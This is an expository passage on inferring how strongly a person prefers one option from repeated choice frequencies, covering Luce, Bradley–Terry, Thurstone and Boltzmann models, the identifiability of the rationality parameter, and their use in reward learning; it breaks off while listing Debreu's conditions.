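# Inferring how strongly a person prefers one option from how often they choose it

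## Preference order, preference strength and inconsistent choice

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists estimate how much more a person values one option than another from how often the person chooses it. Suppose a café offers a regular customer tea or coffee at the same price every morning for a hundred mornings. If she chooses coffee every time, an observer may conclude that she ranks coffee above tea, but can tell little about how strongly she prefers it. A customer who never makes mistakes would choose coffee every time whether she liked it slightly better or detested tea. If she instead chooses coffee eighty times and tea twenty times, the observer may still conclude that she ranks coffee higher, as long as the twenty teas are mistakes of some kind and not, say, the result of a taste for variety. If her mistakes also become rarer as the gap in value between two drinks widens,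 the 80–20 split indicates a gap of a certain size, wider than the gap behind a 60–40 split and narrower than the gap behind a 95–5 split.

So a customer who errs can reveal more than one who never does, but only if her errors follow that pattern. People do choose inconsistently. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments from 1959 onwards in which people faced the same decision several times and often chose differently. It is harder to tell whether their inconsistency follows the pattern.

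### Order, size and kinds of scale

Ordinal information is only the ranking of the options, such as coffee first, tea second and cocoa third. Cardinal information is the relative size of the gaps between them, for example that the preference for coffee over tea is three times as strong as the preference for tea over cocoa.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how far their numbers can be changed without losing any of the facts they represent. Stevens, a psychologist, was responding to a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, whose 19 members had spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured and never agreed. One member held that a law about the quantity of a sensation is meaningless until somebody explains what it would mean to add two sensations. The same objection applies to preference, since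 likings can't be laid end to end and added as lengths can. Stevens replied that measurement needs only a consistent rule for assigning numbers, and that physical addition is one of several possible bases for such a rule.

An ordinal scale keeps its meaning if its numbers are replaced with any others in the same order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. If three minerals have hardness 1, 2 and 3, the numbers 1, 50 and 51 would serve as well, so the sizes of the differences between the numbers mean nothing. Stevens also pointed out that a mean computed on an ordinal scale is in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal.

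An interval scale permits only a change of zero and unit, which replaces each number x with ax + b, where a is positive. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is one such change. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The upper gap is twice the lower gap on both scales (20 against 10, and 36 against 18), because the conversion preserves the ratios between gaps. It doesn't preserve the ratios between readings, since 40 is twice 20 but 104 is not twice 68.

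On a ratio scale, only the unit is arbitrary. Length, for example, has a true zero, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in feet.

Narens (1981) defines the three scale types by the same permitted changes and adds that anyone who assumes a variable has a particular type of scale is already making empirical assumptions about the variable. An observer who puts the value of coffee and tea on an interval scale must therefore make some factual claim about the customer. If the observer infers the values from choice frequencies, that claim is about how the customer makes mistakes.

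### The basic terms and the four models

The choice frequency, written p(a,b), is the probability that the person picks a when offered a and b. An observer estimates it from repeated choices. The odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A frequency of 80% gives odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386, and 50% gives odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds are convenient because swapping the two options only flips the sign. For example, the customer chooses tea over coffee 20% of the time, which gives log-odds of −1.386.

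Strength of preference is how much more a person values one option than another. Utility, written u, assigns each option a number so that the difference between two options' numbers expresses the strength of preference between them. A link function is a curve that turns this difference into a choice probability. The probability is one half when the difference is zero and rises towards 1 as the difference grows. To infer strength of preference, the observer starts with a choice frequency and uses the curve to find the utility difference that would produce it.

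A perfectly rational chooser picks the option they value more every time. For such a person, the link function is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 where the difference in value is zero. Every positive difference yields the same frequency of 100%, so nobody can infer the size of the difference from the frequency. Statisticians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Unlimited choices between tea, coffee and cocoa would identify a perfectly rational customer's ranking of the drinks, but not how much more they value one than another.

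Four models of imperfect choice recur in the literature. In Luce's model, each option has a positive number v, its Luce value, and the person chooses a over b with probability v(a)/(v(a)+v(b)). In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing a over b equal the difference in their utilities multiplied by a constant β, which many authors set to 1. In Thurstone's model, the person's impression of each option's value varies from one occasion to the next, and they pick the option that seems better at the time. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the person chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(βu), where u is the option's utility. With two options, this is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model.

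The constant β, called the rationality parameter, measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. When β is 0, the person is equally likely to choose either option. As β goes to infinity, the probability that they choose the option with higher utility approaches 1.

### From handwriting to reward learning

The idea that how often people confuse two things can measure how far apart they are comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation relates to physical stimuli, which Gustav Fechner established in the nineteenth century. The closer two lines are in length, the more often people misjudge which is longer, and the same is true of the brightness of lights and the number of dots in a cloud. Psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* turned this regularity into a method for measuring qualities that have no physical magnitude, such as the excellence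 of handwriting.

In Thurstone's model, an observer compares the same two specimens many times. Each specimen produces an impression of excellence that varies between occasions but is usually close to its most common value. The distance between two specimens on Thurstone's scale is the distance between their most common impressions. The smaller this distance, the more the impressions overlap and the more often the observer reverses his judgment. An analyst who knows or assumes how much the impressions fluctuate, and whether they fluctuate together, can therefore calculate the distance from the proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen. The analyst sets the zero at one specimen and uses the size of its fluctuations as the unit, so the result is an interval scale, like temperature.

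He acknowledged that much of this was a matter of definition. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and spaced it so that the impressions of any one specimen would follow a normal distribution. He thought he could test this construction by checking whether a spacing derived from one specimen agreed with the spacing derived from its neighbours. He expected other shapes of distribution to fail that test, but said he had not yet shown that the normal curve was the only one to pass.

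Thurstone drew on Fechner's work, but their laws relate different quantities. *Three Psychophysical Laws* compares both with Weber's law, which relates the physical magnitudes of stimuli to how often people confuse them: if people pick out the heavier of a 100-gram and a 105-gram weight three times in four, they should do equally well with 200 and 210 grams. Fechner's law relates physical magnitude to sensation, which grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, and could in principle hold for people who never confused two stimuli. Thurstone's law relates confusion to sensation without using physical magnitude, so it can be applied to preferences. Whether coffee is better than tea has no correct answer to check against, as the weights do, but Thurstone's method requires only the proportion of judgments that go the same way.

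Dzhafarov and Colonius reread Fechner's texts and found that neither of his two derivations of the subjective scale uses just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. He regarded counting them as an approximation, though the usual account says he built the scale by counting them as equal steps. The inference from how often people confuse two things to how far apart they are on a subjective scale therefore owes more to Thurstone than that account suggests.

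The later models were derived differently but gave nearly the same results. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s for chess tournaments in which not every player meets every other, and Elo chess ratings use the same model in different units. In 1959, the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the Luce values from the axiom that the relative odds of picking one item over another do not change when other items are added to the menu or removed. He also included a table comparing his predictions for pairs with those of the simplest version of Thurstone's model, and they were virtually identical.

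Many economists had meanwhile settled on the opposite view, that utility expresses only the order of a person's preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1934 paper by John Hicks and Roy Allen for this neoclassical position. It has a solid argument behind it, since a shopper who always buys the best bundle she can afford will buy the same bundle under any increasing transformation of her utilities. The sizes of the gaps between her utilities therefore don't help explain what she buys. When Thurstone tried in 1931 to measure indifference curves, which join bundles that a person values equally, economists criticised the experiment severely, in part because his subject made only hypothetical choices.

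The argument that choices reveal only preference order assumes a shopper who makes no mistakes. In 1958, the economist Gérard Debreu allowed for mistakes and used them to define utility. As Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report the definition, u is a utility function if the person chooses a over b more often than c over d exactly when u(a) − u(b) is larger than u(c) − u(d). All four models share this idea, but the definition doesn't assume any particular curve. If a customer picks coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time, the utility gap between coffee and tea is larger than the gap between tea and cocoa, but Debreu's definition doesn't determine by how much.

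Economists now widely use models of this family, called random utility models, as do researchers in marketing and political science. The person chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε is positive, where ε is a random error whose distribution, in the standard versions, does not depend on the options. Wide use does not settle the old dispute, because an economist can fit such a model purely as a description of behaviour and give the utility differences no meaning. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concede that this "as if" reading is possible, but they defend the more literal one. They support it with evidence about when people err, since a good fit alone would not be enough.

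Computer scientists adopted the same formulas for reward learning, in which a machine infers what a person values from their choices and then acts on the estimate. Machine-learning researchers call this learned utility a "reward". Often, a person compares two of a system's outputs and picks the better one, and a program adjusts its reward estimates until the Bradley–Terry model fits the recorded picks. Developers train language models with a reward estimated this way, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

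### Why a machine needs the size of the gap

For some tasks, a ranking is enough. If a program has to book one journey for its user and the outcome of every option is certain, it needs only the user's top-ranked option. How strongly the user prefers that option to the next best makes no difference to the booking.

Suppose a program must book two trips for a user on one budget. The user ranks a direct train (A) above a train with one change (B), and B above an overnight coach (C). The budget covers either B on both trips or A on one and C on the other. Compared with booking B twice, booking A and C gains the difference in utility between A and B on one trip and loses the difference between B and C on the other. If the utilities of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, so the program should book B twice. If they are 10, 1 and 0, the gain is 9 and the loss is 1, so it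 should book A and C. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the program cannot decide from the ranking alone.

The program needs only an interval scale, so it doesn't require an absolute measure of how good the coach is. Doubling the utilities 10, 9 and 0 and adding 5 gives 25, 23 and 5. The gain is then 2 and the loss is 18, and the advice stays the same.

If the user ranked whole packages, such as "two Bs" against "an A and a C", the program could work from ordinal information alone. This is practical for two trips but not for ten, because ten trips with three options each give 59,049 packages, too many for anyone to rank. Estimating the gaps once and adding them up takes far less effort, but it assumes that the value of one trip does not depend on the others. That assumption fails for a traveller who can bear one night on a coach but not two in a row.

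Preference order is also not always enough to rank risky options. Take a user who prefers the direct train (A) to B, and B to the coach (C). If the user weighs outcomes by their probabilities, an even chance of A or C is better for them than a certain B only if they prefer A to B more strongly than B to C. Choices between lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities, are therefore a separate source of cardinal information.

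## What an 80% choice frequency says about relative value

Choices between sure things can also provide cardinal information if the observer assumes a model of how the person errs. The café customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time, and simple algebra converts that frequency into a number. The number is harder to interpret than to calculate, because it is a ratio between two values in Luce's model and a difference between two utilities in the Bradley–Terry model, although both models describe the same behaviour.

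### From frequency to odds

In Luce's model, the customer's probability of choosing coffee is coffee's share of the two Luce values:

p(coffee, tea) = v(coffee) / (v(coffee) + v(tea))

She chooses tea on all the other mornings, so:

1 − p(coffee, tea) = v(tea) / (v(coffee) + v(tea))

Dividing one equation by the other cancels the denominator they share:

v(coffee) / v(tea) = p / (1 − p) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

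Coffee's Luce value is therefore four times tea's. Any pair of values in that ratio, such as 4 and 1 or 400 and 100, produces the 80%, and no other pair does. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) restates Luce's general result that if a person's choice probabilities obey Luce's axiom on every menu made from a set of options, those probabilities determine all the Luce values up to multiplication by one constant. In Stevens's terms, Luce values form a ratio scale.

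The ratios also link one comparison to another. Suppose the customer chooses tea over cocoa 60% of the time, which gives odds of 1.5. Coffee's value is then 4 times tea's, and tea's is 1.5 times cocoa's, so coffee's must be 6 times cocoa's. Odds of 6 correspond to a frequency of 6/7, or 85.7%. The observer can predict this without ever having seen her choose between coffee and cocoa, and if she went on to choose coffee only 70% of the time, that would count against the model. (The normal curve of Thurstone's model leads to 86.3%, so this comparison would hardly help to choose between the two.)

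Yellott restricts his results to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If the customer chose coffee every time, we would have to divide 1 by 0, and no finite ratio of values would fit.

### From ratios to differences

To move from Luce values to utilities, write v = exp(βu). The ratio of two Luce values becomes exp(β(u(coffee) − u(tea))), and taking logarithms gives:

β(u(coffee) − u(tea)) = ln 4 = 1.386

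The exponential may look like an arbitrary choice, but there is an argument for it. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, uses it in a paper on how an artificial agent ought to choose, and credits Luce with having made the same argument in 1959. Assume that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities, and let ψ be the function that turns a difference into odds. The gap between coffee and cocoa is the sum of the gap between coffee and tea and the gap between tea and cocoa. The odds, however, multiply. So ψ must turn sums into products:

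ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂)

The only increasing functions that turn sums into products are exponentials of the form exp(βd), with β greater than zero. The proof requires menus of at least three options, because with only two, any increasing function of the difference satisfies Pitis's axioms. Even with three or more options, the proof doesn't determine β, because the exponential turns sums into products whether β is 0.1 or 10.

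The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to every utility changes no choice probability. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives this as the reason utilities are not identifiable without a further constraint. The usual remedy is to fix the utility of one reference option. If the observer sets tea at 0 and β at 1, coffee's utility is 1.386 and cocoa's is −0.405. Cocoa's negative utility means only that the customer ranks it below tea, not that she dislikes it.

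A single reference option is enough only if comparisons connect it to all the others. Suppose the customer sometimes chooses between coffee and tea and sometimes between two cakes, but never between a drink and a cake. Adding 5 to the utilities of both cakes would leave every observed frequency unchanged, so the observer can't tell whether she values the better cake more than coffee. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a method of learning rewards from preference strength, gives the formal condition for estimating Bradley–Terry utilities: the network of comparisons must be strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. A cake that won every comparison would violate this condition even if the customer had compared it with everything on the menu.

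### What the 4 is a ratio of

With β at 1, an 80% choice frequency means that coffee's utility to her is 1.386 higher than tea's, but it doesn't determine the ratio between them. Odds of 4 therefore don't imply that coffee has four times the utility of tea. Utilities of 2.386 and 1 produce the 80%, and so do 11.386 and 10, but coffee's utility is 2.39 times tea's in the first case and 1.14 times in the second. The ratio depends on where the zero is set, as it does with temperatures in Celsius.

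Somebody might reply that the Luce values are the real values, and that these do stand in a ratio of 4 to 1. But this assumes that the odds rise in direct proportion to what the customer cares about, and they may rise faster or slower. Suppose that her true valuations are positive numbers w with a meaningful zero, and that they enter Luce's model through a power, v = w^β. (Versions of Luce's model with fixed scales and exponents are among those that Aczél, Gilányi and colleagues, in *Consistent Aggregation of Simply Scalable Families of Choice Probabilities*, characterise mathematically.) Odds of 4 then imply:

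w(coffee) / w(tea) = 4^(1/β)

A customer who chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time values coffee four times as much as tea if β is 1, twice as much if β is 2, and sixteen times as much if β is one half.

The power formula and the utility formula are the same model, since setting u equal to ln w turns one into the other. Observing more choices between coffee and tea can't show whether the customer's strength of preference is the difference in u or the ratio in w. An observer who wants to add values across occasions, like the program that books two trips on one budget, has to decide whether to add u or w.

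The relative size of the gaps between options depends on which quantity adds. The Luce values of coffee, tea and cocoa are in the proportions 6 to 1.5 to 1. If Luce values add, the gap between coffee and tea is 4.5 and the gap between tea and cocoa is 0.5, a ratio of 9. If w adds and β is 2, the three valuations are the square roots of 6, 1.5 and 1, and the ratio falls to 5.45. If utilities add, it is 3.42. The Bradley–Terry model is compatible with all three, so using its utilities to measure strength of preference requires an assumption about the person that the model's fit does not establish.

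### What survives when β is unknown

If strength of preference is the difference in utility, the observer can find the ratio of two preference strengths without knowing β. The customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 60% of the time. Each frequency gives an equation for a utility gap. The observer needs β to calculate the size of either gap, but because the same β appears in both equations, it cancels when one gap is divided by the other.

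| β | Gap between coffee and tea (ln 4 / β) | Gap between tea and cocoa (ln 1.5 / β) | Ratio of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 0.81 | 3.42 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 3.42 |

The customer's preference for coffee over tea is 3.42 times as strong as her preference for tea over cocoa. Debreu's definition of utility established only that it was stronger. The ratio comes from assuming a logistic curve, and another link function would change it somewhat (the normal curve gives 3.32).

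Many decisions can be made from the log-odds without knowing β, which measures how carefully the traveller chooses. Suppose the traveller from the two-trip example picks the direct train over the train with one change 80% of the time, and the train with one change over the overnight coach 95% of the time. The log-odds are 1.386 and 2.944. Compared with booking the one-change train for both trips, booking the direct train for one and the coach for the other gains 1.386/β on the first and loses 2.944/β on the second. The loss is larger for every positive β, so the program can book the one-change train for both trips.

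The same ratio leads to a prediction about risk. On the café customer's scale, tea lies 0.405/β above cocoa and coffee lies 1.792/β above cocoa. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities, she should be indifferent between getting tea for certain and a gamble that gives her coffee with probability 0.405/1.792, or about 23%, and cocoa otherwise. Again, β cancels. But the prediction also assumes that the utilities behind her everyday mistakes are the same ones she uses to evaluate gambles, which the Bradley–Terry model does not guarantee.

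This reasoning requires β to be the same in both comparisons. Suppose the customer chooses between coffee and tea when she is half asleep, with a β of 1, and between tea and cocoa in the afternoon, with a β of 2. Her true gaps in value are then 1.386 and 0.203, a ratio of 6.8. An observer who assumed a constant β would calculate a ratio of 3.42.

β may also vary with the way a person expresses a preference. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, point out that demonstrating a task to a robot can be much harder than saying which of two attempts was better, so the demonstrations should contain more mistakes. Earlier work, they observe, often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. Setting β to 1 is harmless if all the data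 come from one kind of choice made under steady conditions, since it only selects a unit. It does harm when the observer combines data with different values of β. If β is really 2 for a person's comparisons and 0.5 for their demonstrations, log-odds of 1.386 represent a gap of 0.69 in one kind of data and 2.77 in the other. An observer who sets both to 1 treats a fourfold difference as no difference at all.

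### Careful people with small stakes and careless people with large ones

Two customers can both choose coffee 80% of the time but differ in how strongly they prefer it. One pays close attention and has a β of 2, but she barely minds which drink she gets, and her utility gap is 0.69. The other orders while reading her phone and has a β of 0.5, but she cares much more about the drink, and her utility gap is 2.77. In both cases, β times the gap is 1.386.

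Watching the two customers for another thousand mornings would give the observer a more exact estimate of the 80%, but neither that nor a longer menu would distinguish the careful customer from the careless one. If the careless customer's utility gaps are all four times the careful customer's, and their β is a quarter as large, the two will behave alike whatever drinks the café offers. In statistical terms, the product of β and the utility gap is identified, but neither factor is identified separately.

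All models of this family have the same problem. In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) try to infer payoffs from how people play games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their model, a player's moves depend on the payoffs divided by a "temperature", which is the reciprocal of β. If payoffs and temperature both double, the players behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore can't tell a highly rational player with little at stake from a highly irrational one with a lot at stake.

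Pitis points out that, for artificial agents, multiplying all rewards by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves every choice probability unchanged. Choice data therefore identify only the product of β and the reward scale, so a claim about the right value of β is meaningless until the reward scale is fixed. Pitis also reviews several independent arguments for the exponential form, from economics, psychology and information theory, and concludes that none of them determines β.

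Thurstone's model has the same gap, although it contains no β. Its predictions depend on the distance between two options relative to how much the person's impressions of them fluctuate, so doubling both the distance and the fluctuations leaves the predictions unchanged. Yellott proves that if all options fluctuate equally, the utilities can be rescaled so that a version with independent fluctuations and a standard deviation of 1 makes the same predictions. He also shows that impressions that rise and fall together are indistinguishable from independent impressions that vary less. For example, a customer who enjoys every drink more on sunny days doesn't choose less consistently, because the weather raises their enjoyment of coffee and tea by the same amount.

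### Fixing the unit by convention

One way to resolve the ambiguity is to fix a unit. Virk and colleagues describe a game's payoffs with one weight for each feature of an outcome, and require the square root of the sum of the squared weights to equal a known value. Their method first estimates the ratio of each weight to the temperature. The temperature is then the factor by which these ratios must be multiplied to meet the requirement. If the frequency of each move is known exactly and the features vary independently enough, the answer is unique unless the players make all their moves equally often.

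The answer depends on the assumed length, but an error in that length has a limited effect. Virk and colleagues simulated a game with twenty moves for each player and eight weights, and gave their program lengths from one tenth to ten times the true value. The estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor as the length, but the relative sizes of the weights were about as accurate as before.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a similar convention to personalise language models. They train each model to do well on one criterion, then blend the models in proportions that suit each user. To find the proportions, they ask the user to choose between pairs of outputs and assume that the log-odds of choosing one output over the other are a weighted sum of their differences in score, divided by a temperature. Under this assumption, a user who gives clarity a weight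 of 3 and brevity a weight of 1, at a temperature of 2, has the same choice probabilities as a user with weights of 6 and 2 at a temperature of 4. Shen and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, so the only solution is 0.75 for clarity and 0.25 for brevity, at a temperature of 0.5.

For blending models, the proportions are enough. But because each user's weights must add up to 1, they don't show whether the user cares passionately about clarity and brevity or hardly cares about either. Users' temperatures may differ, but a high temperature could mean carelessness or indifference, so the observer still can't tell how much each user cares. The weights let her compare one person's preferences with each other, but they can't establish how much any of them matters on a scale that has meaning outside the model.

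### Measuring β with a known reward

An alternative is to measure β in a task where the experimenter already knows the values. Ghosal and colleagues do this in a calibration phase, giving people a reward function and asking them to respond as if it were their own. The tasks involve finding a route across a grid of coloured squares, where each colour carries a known reward. The researchers collect five responses to each of four reward functions, then choose the β that makes the person's responses most probable.

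Suppose one route is worth 5 points and another 3, and a person picks the better route 80% of the time. The gap is 2 points, so β is 1.386/2, or 0.69 per point. If the same person later chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time, the observer can infer that coffee is worth 2 points more to them than tea.

This inference assumes that the person is as careful with their own preferences as with an assigned set of points. There is no strong reason to expect this, because mistakes in the grid task come from miscounting squares or misremembering what a colour is worth, while mistakes at the café come from habit, mood or inattention. The assumption is more plausible when the calibration task closely resembles the real one.

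Ghosal and colleagues used calibration because it was simple, and they do not show that it is necessary. They say that in practice one could fit β to choices made under an unknown reward by averaging over the rewards the person might have. But this average requires a prior distribution, which specifies how likely each possible reward is before any choices are observed. A prior that assigns high probability to gaps of about 1 and low probability to gaps of about 100 already sets the scale, so the unit comes from the prior rather than from the person's choices.

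### Supplying a zero and a unit

To say how many times as much coffee is worth as tea, or how large the gap between them is, an observer needs a zero point and a unit, which a ranking of gaps doesn't provide. Psychologists and economists have several ways to supply them, and each adds its own assumption.

The simplest way to set a zero point is to include "no drink" as an option. Suppose the customer picks coffee over no drink 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.944. Since coffee lies 1.386 above tea, tea lies 1.558 above no drink, and she should choose tea over no drink about 83% of the time. If no drink has a value of zero, coffee is worth 2.944/1.558, or about 1.9 times as much as tea. β cancels in this ratio, which is well below the fourfold ratio of the Luce values. This method also assumes that no drink has the same value in every comparison, which fails if she sometimes has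 a drink at home before she comes in.

This works badly for things that nobody refuses. Hardly anyone turns down a free birthday present, so the frequency would be close to 100% for every present and the log-odds would be huge or infinite. One solution is to offer two presents together against a third. Suppose a person picks a watch over a mug 90% of the time (log-odds 2.197), and picks the watch over the mug and a book together 50% of the time. If the values of presents add, the book's value equals the difference between the watch and the mug, so the book is worth 2.197/β more than nothing. If the person also picks the book over the mug 60% of the time, the mug is worth 0.405/β less than the book, or 1.792/β. The book is therefore worth 1.23 times as much as the mug, whatever β is. The calculation assumes that values add, which is false for a left shoe and a right shoe, or for two copies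 of the same book.

Lotteries are another way to find the zero. If the person weighs outcomes by their probabilities, a ticket that gives the watch with probability q, and otherwise nothing, is worth q times as much as the watch. On the figures above, the watch is worth 3.989/β, so the person should choose a guaranteed book and a 55% chance of the watch equally often.

The two methods rest on different assumptions, but they agreed when tested on the same four birthday gifts. In 1960, Shuford, Jones and Bock, in *A Rational Origin Obtained by the Method of Contingent Paired Comparisons*, used choices between lotteries to estimate the gifts' utilities relative to receiving nothing. An earlier experiment had used choices between single objects and pairs, and the two gave scales with the same zero and unit. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone also mentions an experiment at his Chapel Hill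 laboratory that located the zero of a utility scale and demonstrated that subjective values add. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, because additivity and the weighing of outcomes by probability could easily have failed in different ways. But four gifts are a narrow sample of what people value, and they were presumably chosen so that they would not complement or replace one another.

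Known quantities of a good can give a scale of value a unit as well as a zero. Suppose the café offers the customer either a coffee or some chocolates. She picks the coffee 80% of the time when the alternative is two chocolates and 60% of the time when it is four. The two extra chocolates reduce the log-odds of her choosing coffee from 1.386 to 0.405, or by 0.49 each. At that rate, the log-odds would reach zero at 4.8 chocolates, so a coffee is worth 4.8 chocolates to her. The gap between coffee and tea, at log-odds of 1.386, is worth 2.8 chocolates. This assumes that each chocolate adds the same value, which is reasonable for the third and fourth but not for the thirtieth.

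The observer can also measure the preference in money, which avoids the link function almost entirely. Suppose both drinks normally cost the same, and the café gradually lowers the price of tea until the customer chooses each drink half the time. If tea is then 40 pence cheaper, the two offers must be equally good for her, so she values coffee 40 pence more than tea. This result holds for every positive β and every link function that gives one half when the difference in value is zero.

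Once the observer knows that the gap is 40 pence, the observer can use the original 80% to calculate β, which is 1.386/40, or 0.035 per penny. The observer can then test the model with a new discount. When tea is 20 pence cheaper, the remaining gap is 20 pence, so the log-odds should be 0.693 and the customer should choose coffee two times in three. If she chose it 75% of the time instead, either the logistic curve or the assumption about money would be wrong.

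This assumes that each penny is worth the same to her at every discount, and that a lower price doesn't change what she thinks of the tea. That is probably close to true for sums under a pound. It is much less safe for jobs or houses, where the amounts are large enough to change how much a further pound is worth to the person. The assumption would also fail, even at 40 pence, for a customer who takes a low price as a sign of poor tea.

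## What the errors must be like for the inference to work

All of these calculations assume that the customer's mistakes become rarer as the gap in value widens. Suppose instead that she orders the drink she likes less on one morning in five, whatever the gap, perhaps because she is distracted and says the wrong word. She would then choose coffee over tea, tea over cocoa and coffee over cocoa 80% of the time each. Utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for coffee, tea and cocoa would produce these frequencies, and so would 10, 1 and 0. As with a customer who never errs, an observer could learn that she ranks coffee first, tea second and cocoa third, but not how large any of the gaps are, however many mornings they watched.

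An observer who applied the Bradley–Terry model to her choices between coffee and tea would find a gap of 1.386 and have no reason to doubt it until they included cocoa. If coffee lies 1.386 above tea and tea lies 1.386 above cocoa, coffee should lie 2.773 above cocoa. But she chooses coffee over cocoa 80% of the time, which gives a gap of 1.386 again.

*Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (Ryan, 2019) defines two classes of model in which the choice frequency depends only on the difference in utility. In a "strict Fechner" model, the link function never falls as the difference grows, but it may stay flat. In a "strong Fechner" model, it always rises. The distracted customer fits a strict Fechner model whose link function is 20% for every negative difference, 50% at zero and 80% for every positive difference. An observer can infer a single difference from a frequency only where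 the link function is rising, because a flat stretch gives the same frequency for a range of differences.

A customer may also make both kinds of error. Suppose she orders at random on one morning in ten and follows the logistic curve on the other nine. She then picks the worse drink at least 5% of the time, however much she dislikes it. If she picks the better drink 94% of the time, the true gap is 4.49, but an observer who didn't know about the random mornings would calculate 2.75. The observer's estimate would be much closer at moderate frequencies. If she picked the better drink 80% of the time, for example, the observer would calculate 1.39 instead of 1.61.

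### The same frequencies under two curves

Even when errors become rarer as the gap between the options grows, the observer has to know how fast. The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model and the normal curve of Thurstone's model both rise steadily from one half towards 1, but they convert frequencies into gaps at different rates. Because each curve has its own unit, the table gives each gap as a multiple of the gap behind an 80% choice frequency.

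| Choice frequency | Logistic curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.58 | 1.52 |
| 95% | 2.12 | 1.95 |
| 99% | 3.31 | 2.76 |
| 99.9% | 4.98 | 3.67 |

The utility gap implied by a 99% choice frequency is 3.31 times the gap implied by 80% under the logistic curve (4.595/1.386) and 2.76 times under the normal curve (2.326/0.842). The curves agree closely up to about 90%. They separate after that because each further unit of utility divides the frequency of rare errors by roughly the same factor under the logistic curve but by a growing factor under the normal curve. Moving from 95% to 99% therefore takes a smaller increase in the gap under the normal curve.

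This difference can change a decision. Suppose a traveller picks the direct train over the train with one change 99% of the time, and the train with one change over the overnight coach 80% of the time. She has four trips to make, and her budget covers either the one-change train for all four or the direct train for one and the coach for the other three. Compared with the first plan, the second gains the larger preference gap once and loses the smaller one three times. The logistic curve gives a gain of 4.595 and a loss of 4.159, so a program using it should choose the second plan. The normal curve gives a gain of 2.326 and a loss of 2.525, so a program using that curve should book the one-change train for all four trips.

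The two-trip example didn't have this problem because it compared only two gaps. The program had to determine only which was larger, and every rising curve ranks two gaps in the same order. The shape of the curve matters when the program weighs several small gaps against one large gap, or when it weights gaps by probabilities.

### A test with three options

The observer can test a curve by checking whether the gaps it implies add up. Suppose another customer chooses coffee over tea 80% of the time and tea over cocoa 80% of the time. Under the logistic curve, the odds of choosing coffee over cocoa should be 4 × 4 = 16, or 94.1% of the time. Under the normal curve, the gap between coffee and cocoa should be 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, which gives 95.4%. A constant error rate would give 80%.

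If the observer knows the two 80% frequencies exactly and accepts a 5% risk of a wrong conclusion in either direction, about 55 choices between coffee and cocoa are enough to tell a constant error rate from the logistic curve. Telling the logistic curve from the normal curve by the same standard takes about 3,300 choices, or nine years at one choice each morning. In practice the observer would also have to estimate the 80% frequencies. With equal numbers of choices for all three pairs, telling the two curves apart would then take about 5,900 choices per pair, nearly 18,000 in total.

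The test needs fewer choices when the chain is longer. With four drinks, each chosen over the next 80% of the time, the curves predict that the first will be chosen over the last 98.5% and 99.4% of the time. About 1,200 choices between those two drinks would then be enough, again if the observer already knew the other frequencies.

Yellott quotes Thurstone suggesting such an experiment, in which somebody would try triangular and other distributions in place of the normal one. Thurstone thought that showing one of them fits best would be "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" yet made in psychological measurement. The question can be answered in principle, because Yellott shows that no other distribution of independent, identically distributed errors can duplicate all the pairwise predictions of the normal model. But an observer with a few hundred choices from one person will usually pick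 a curve for convenience, and the ratios at the bottom of the table will depend on which curve they pick.

### Debreu's theorem

Debreu's definition of utility doesn't require choosing a curve, because it uses only the ordering of the choice frequencies. His 1958 paper, *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, gives conditions under which that ordering determines the relative sizes of all the utility gaps.

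Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, report three conditions, which must hold for all the options in the set:

1. *The quadruple condition.* If p(a,b) ≥ p(c,d), then p(a,c) ≥ p(b,d).
2. *Solvability*, as Ryan calls it. If p(b,a) ≥ q ≥ p(c,a), the set contains some option d for which p(d,a) = q.
3. *Continuity.* The frequency p(x,z) depends continuously on p(x,y) and p(y,z).

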